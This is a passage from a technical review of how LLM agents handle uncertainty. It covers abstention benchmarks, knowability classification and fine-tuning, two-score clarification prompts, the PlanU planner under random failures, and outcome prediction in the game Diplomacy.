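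In working environments, agents also have trouble deciding when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), as Aggarwal describes it, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and abstain from the other. The best model had a paired accuracy of 59.5 per cent, and skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) studies when an agent should stop acting. An abstention score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that recognised chance from one that only noticed that something was missing.

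### Classifying the question before acting

The most useful result for the case for separation came when Aggarwal changed the instructions so that the models had to say whether a question was knowable before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called the question irreducibly uncertain 90 per cent of the time. They then committed on only 0.4 per cent of the questions they had classified this way, or 0.9 per cent with the full panel. Overall commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent. These figures imply that nearly all the remaining commitments came from the tenth of responses that had not called the question irreducible, so the models' choices closely followed their classifications.

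To check whether any extra instructions would make the models more careful, Aggarwal used a control paragraph of the same length that told them to be thorough and diligent. Commitment fell only to 47.6 per cent, so asking about knowability had an effect of its own. But the control did not mention uncertainty. Asking for a single confidence score before the choice would have been a better control, because it would show whether the kind of uncertainty matters or only thinking about uncertainty at all. The wording of the options may also have contributed. The option to decline described the outcome as "genuinely unpredictable", so a model that had just called the question irreducible only had to pick the matching option.

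Another of Aggarwal's results suggests that a single number can often be enough to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Six open models estimated their predictive advantage on each question. The best cut-off on these estimates separated the two kinds of question with 83.7 per cent accuracy, while the models' own choices were right 67.9 per cent of the time. The models therefore did not make full use of their estimates, which measured overall confidence rather than how much of their uncertainty was epistemic.

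Training can change this behaviour too. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. On the original 40 cases, the trained model never committed, whatever the panel. Aggarwal also tested it on questions such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes' time would ring before the hour, to check that it had not merely learned to decline questions about the future. It declined none of those, but it declined every question about a hidden present fact, such as the result of a die that someone has rolled and covered.

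Aggarwal counts 39 of the 54 questions about hidden facts as epistemic and 15 as aleatoric, yet the trained model declined them all. The correct response to an epistemic question may be to look for the answer, for example by lifting the cover off a die that has already been rolled. But searching was never the right action in the training data, so training gave the model no incentive to learn when a check would help. The model learned to recognise that it could not answer, which is valuable, but not whether the cause was missing information or chance.

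The training was also fragile. When the required format did not allow reasoning, the model often searched instead of declining, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. In one run of a variant trained on 516 cases, the model answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather and gave a probability for each answer.

### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

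Many agents that use uncertainty to choose actions rely on a single score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which an agent abstains or calls a tool when a score such as entropy passes a threshold. One exception in the survey is ConfuseBench, which first identifies whether the agent's confusion comes from missing knowledge, limited ability or an ambiguous question. It has no separate category for random outcomes.

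Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has an agent report two numbers at every step: its confidence that the next action will bring the task closer to completion, and its doubt about the request, from 0 if the user has specified everything that matters to 1 if critical details are missing. If the doubt reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. An agent with a single confidence score can't easily tell whether to ask, because a hard task and a vague request may both lower the score.

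Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. In one, an agent shops for a product in a simulated store, and in the other, it does household chores in a text-based simulation. If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full request and continued. Matsnev compared the two-number prompt with two prompts that ask for a single confidence score, one of which also keeps past scores in the agent's memory. Matsnev ran each prompt on 100 tasks per benchmark with each of five models.

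The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of vague tasks on which it asked. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent was right to ask or right not to ask. The table shows the published figures averaged over the five models, along with figures for an agent that asks on every task.

| Prompt | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: accuracy | Shopping: tasks completed | Household: F1 | Household: accuracy | Household: tasks completed |
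|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 32% | 10.0% | 0.39 | 58% | 41.2% |
| One score, kept in memory | 0.21 | 29% | 7.9% | 0.50 | 63% | 41.1% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.68 | 68% | 37.3% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | – | 0.67 | 50% | – |

The agents with two scores asked at better moments than the agents with one. But in the shopping benchmark, their average accuracy was no better than that of an agent that always asked or one that never asked. F1 scores in that benchmark ranged across models from 0.15 for GPT-5.1 to 0.76 for GLM-4.7.

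Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp completed 54.0 per cent of household tasks when it reported one score and 22.9 per cent when it reported two. Across all five of the study's benchmarks, Matsnev found a small average loss, from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent, and suggests that judging the request takes effort the agent would otherwise spend on the task.

This comparison tests the effect of separating the two uncertainties better than most, because the other agents had a single score. It still does not isolate that effect. All the prompts included an instruction to ask if the goal was ambiguous, but only the two-score prompt also included a fixed threshold for asking and an instruction to be meticulous about any detail left open. An agent with one score might have asked more often with the same instructions.

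The two scores also do not correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome. When the request is clear, each score should be the same in the RANDOM and UNKNOWN cases, so an agent can use the scores to decide when to consult the user but not whether to query the server.

Even a single confidence score may contain less information than it seems to. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict reliability better than a baseline that used only the step number. Similarly, Matsnev found that in the household benchmark, the product of GPT-5.1's confidences at every step predicted success with a ranking score between 0.90 and 0.96 for the three prompts, where 0.5 is chance. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the scores were still between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs were longer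 than successful ones, and the product mostly reflected the length of the run.

### Planning when actions fail at random

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) deals with real randomness in the results of actions. It starts with a choice between two investments. One always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The safe investment is better because the risky one pays only 0.6 on average. But RAP, an earlier planner in which a language model both proposes actions and predicts their results, keeps only the most frequent result of each action, so it values the risky investment at 1 and chooses it.

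PlanU builds a search tree in which one action can lead to several states. For each action it stores a set of quantiles, values that divide the range of possible returns into equally likely parts, and updates them as results come in. The planner favours actions with a high value and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. To compute the bonus, PlanU trains a small network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is poor in states the agent has seldom visited.

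This bonus behaves more like a measure of the agent's ignorance, although Deng and colleagues present it as an estimate of environmental uncertainty. The fixed network always gives the same output for a given state, so the imitation improves as the state recurs, however random the results of actions there may be. Once the agent has enough experience, the quantiles mainly represent randomness. PlanU thus contains rough counterparts of both kinds of uncertainty, though Deng and colleagues do not describe them that way.

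PlanU was tested on robot block-stacking tasks in which each action had a 20 per cent chance of failing. The table shows the share of tasks completed, grouped by the minimum number of steps needed. RAP-E is a version of RAP whose search takes epistemic uncertainty into account.

| Language model | Planner | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RAP | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
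| Mistral-7B | RAP-E | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | PlanU | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RAP | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RAP-E | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | PlanU | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

PlanU did much better than the others with Mistral-7B, but its advantage nearly disappeared on the longer tasks with the DeepSeek model. It completed 38 per cent of 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, compared with 23 per cent for the best alternative. In an online shop with random network failures, it met all of the user's requirements in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent, although that test had only ten tasks.

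These results show that a planner should allow for random failures, but not that it should distinguish them from its own ignorance. No version of PlanU in these tests used a single measure of total uncertainty. By default, PlanU reduces each set of quantiles to its mean before choosing an action, so the spread of the returns does not directly affect the choice. When Deng and colleagues replaced the quantiles with a plain average, the planner learned more slowly on one task and failed to find the best plan on another. The benefit must therefore come from how the estimates are learned.

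The investment example can be changed so that the separation would matter, as it did for the ten databases that shared one unknown version. Suppose the agent will invest ten times, and the risky investment either always pays 1, with probability 0.6, or never pays. Choosing the safe investment every time earns 9. Trying the risky one first and then continuing with whichever is better earns, on average,

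$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (0 + 9 \times 0.9) = 9.24$$

If each payment is random instead, the agent should choose the safe investment throughout. An experiment with both versions would show whether a planner acts differently depending on the kind of uncertainty, but the published task includes only the random version.

Deng and colleagues contrast environmental uncertainty with "LLM uncertainty", meaning that a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Their planner, PlanU, reduces this variation by treating two descriptions as the same state if an encoder maps them to similar vectors. This makes sense when the descriptions differ only in wording. Shuffling the prompt or adding irrelevant information slowed PlanU only slightly. However, variation in output is not the same as ignorance, since a model can be consistently wrong, and a model that knows the odds of a random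 outcome should still vary its predictions.

PlanU also depends on being able to try actions repeatedly, because its simulation phase takes the next state from the environment rather than from the language model's prediction. An agent could do this in a sandbox it can reset, but not on a live database, where it has to predict the result before acting.

### Predicting the effects of untried actions

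*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The game has no chance element, so the current board and everyone's orders determine the next board. The researchers gave language models either all the orders or only one player's. A model that has all the orders and still predicts the wrong board has failed to learn or apply the rules, which is an epistemic error. With only one player's orders, even perfect knowledge of the rules would leave the result uncertain.

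The researchers also replaced the player's orders with orders the player never gave, and used a program that applies the rules to find out what would have happened. Sometimes the new orders led to the same board as the old ones. The last two columns of the table show how often the models predicted a difference in these cases.

| Model | Whole board right, own orders only | Whole board right, all orders | False difference, own orders only | False difference, all orders |
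|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on past games | 20.8% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 7.5% | 40.5% | 40.4% | 83.3% |

Giving the fine-tuned model everyone's orders made both kinds of prediction much better. Ni and colleagues explain that a model without the other players' orders has to assume some, and may assume different ones for the old and the new action. The predicted difference then includes the effect of that change in orders. An agent comparing two actions on a server could make the same mistake by assuming the old software version in one prediction and the new version in the other. It should assume the same version in both, and repeat the comparison for each version it considers possible. This would not always be enough, since GPT-6-Sol predicted false differences more often when it had all the orders.

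The drop from 65.1 to 20.8 per cent does not show how much of the uncertainty is irreducible. Some of it may come from choices that nobody could foresee, and some from what the model has failed to learn about how people play. Longer histories and larger models helped only a little, which might suggest real unpredictability. But no one knows the best score a model could reach without access to the other players' orders.

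Ni and colleagues had a language model predict the board after each of up to ten candidate sets of orders, and an agent used the predictions to choose among them. The agent benefited when the model was given all the orders. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, the agent gained almost nothing, and the predicted benefit of its choice kept rising with the number of candidates while the actual benefit did not.

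Choosing the highest of several uncertain predictions tends to produce this result. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of one supply centre, the unit of territory that players compete for. The highest prediction will then be about 1.5 centres too high on average. If the model accurately represents how the other players tend to behave, and the errors come only from sampling one random set of their orders for each action, averaging over 100 independent sets would reduce the excess to about 0.15 centres. If the model is wrong about how the others play, averaging will not remove the resulting errors, and the agent needs a better model or a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. Ni and colleagues recommend planning with a distribution over the other players' actions, which addresses the random errors, but they did not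 test whether an agent that estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately would choose better.
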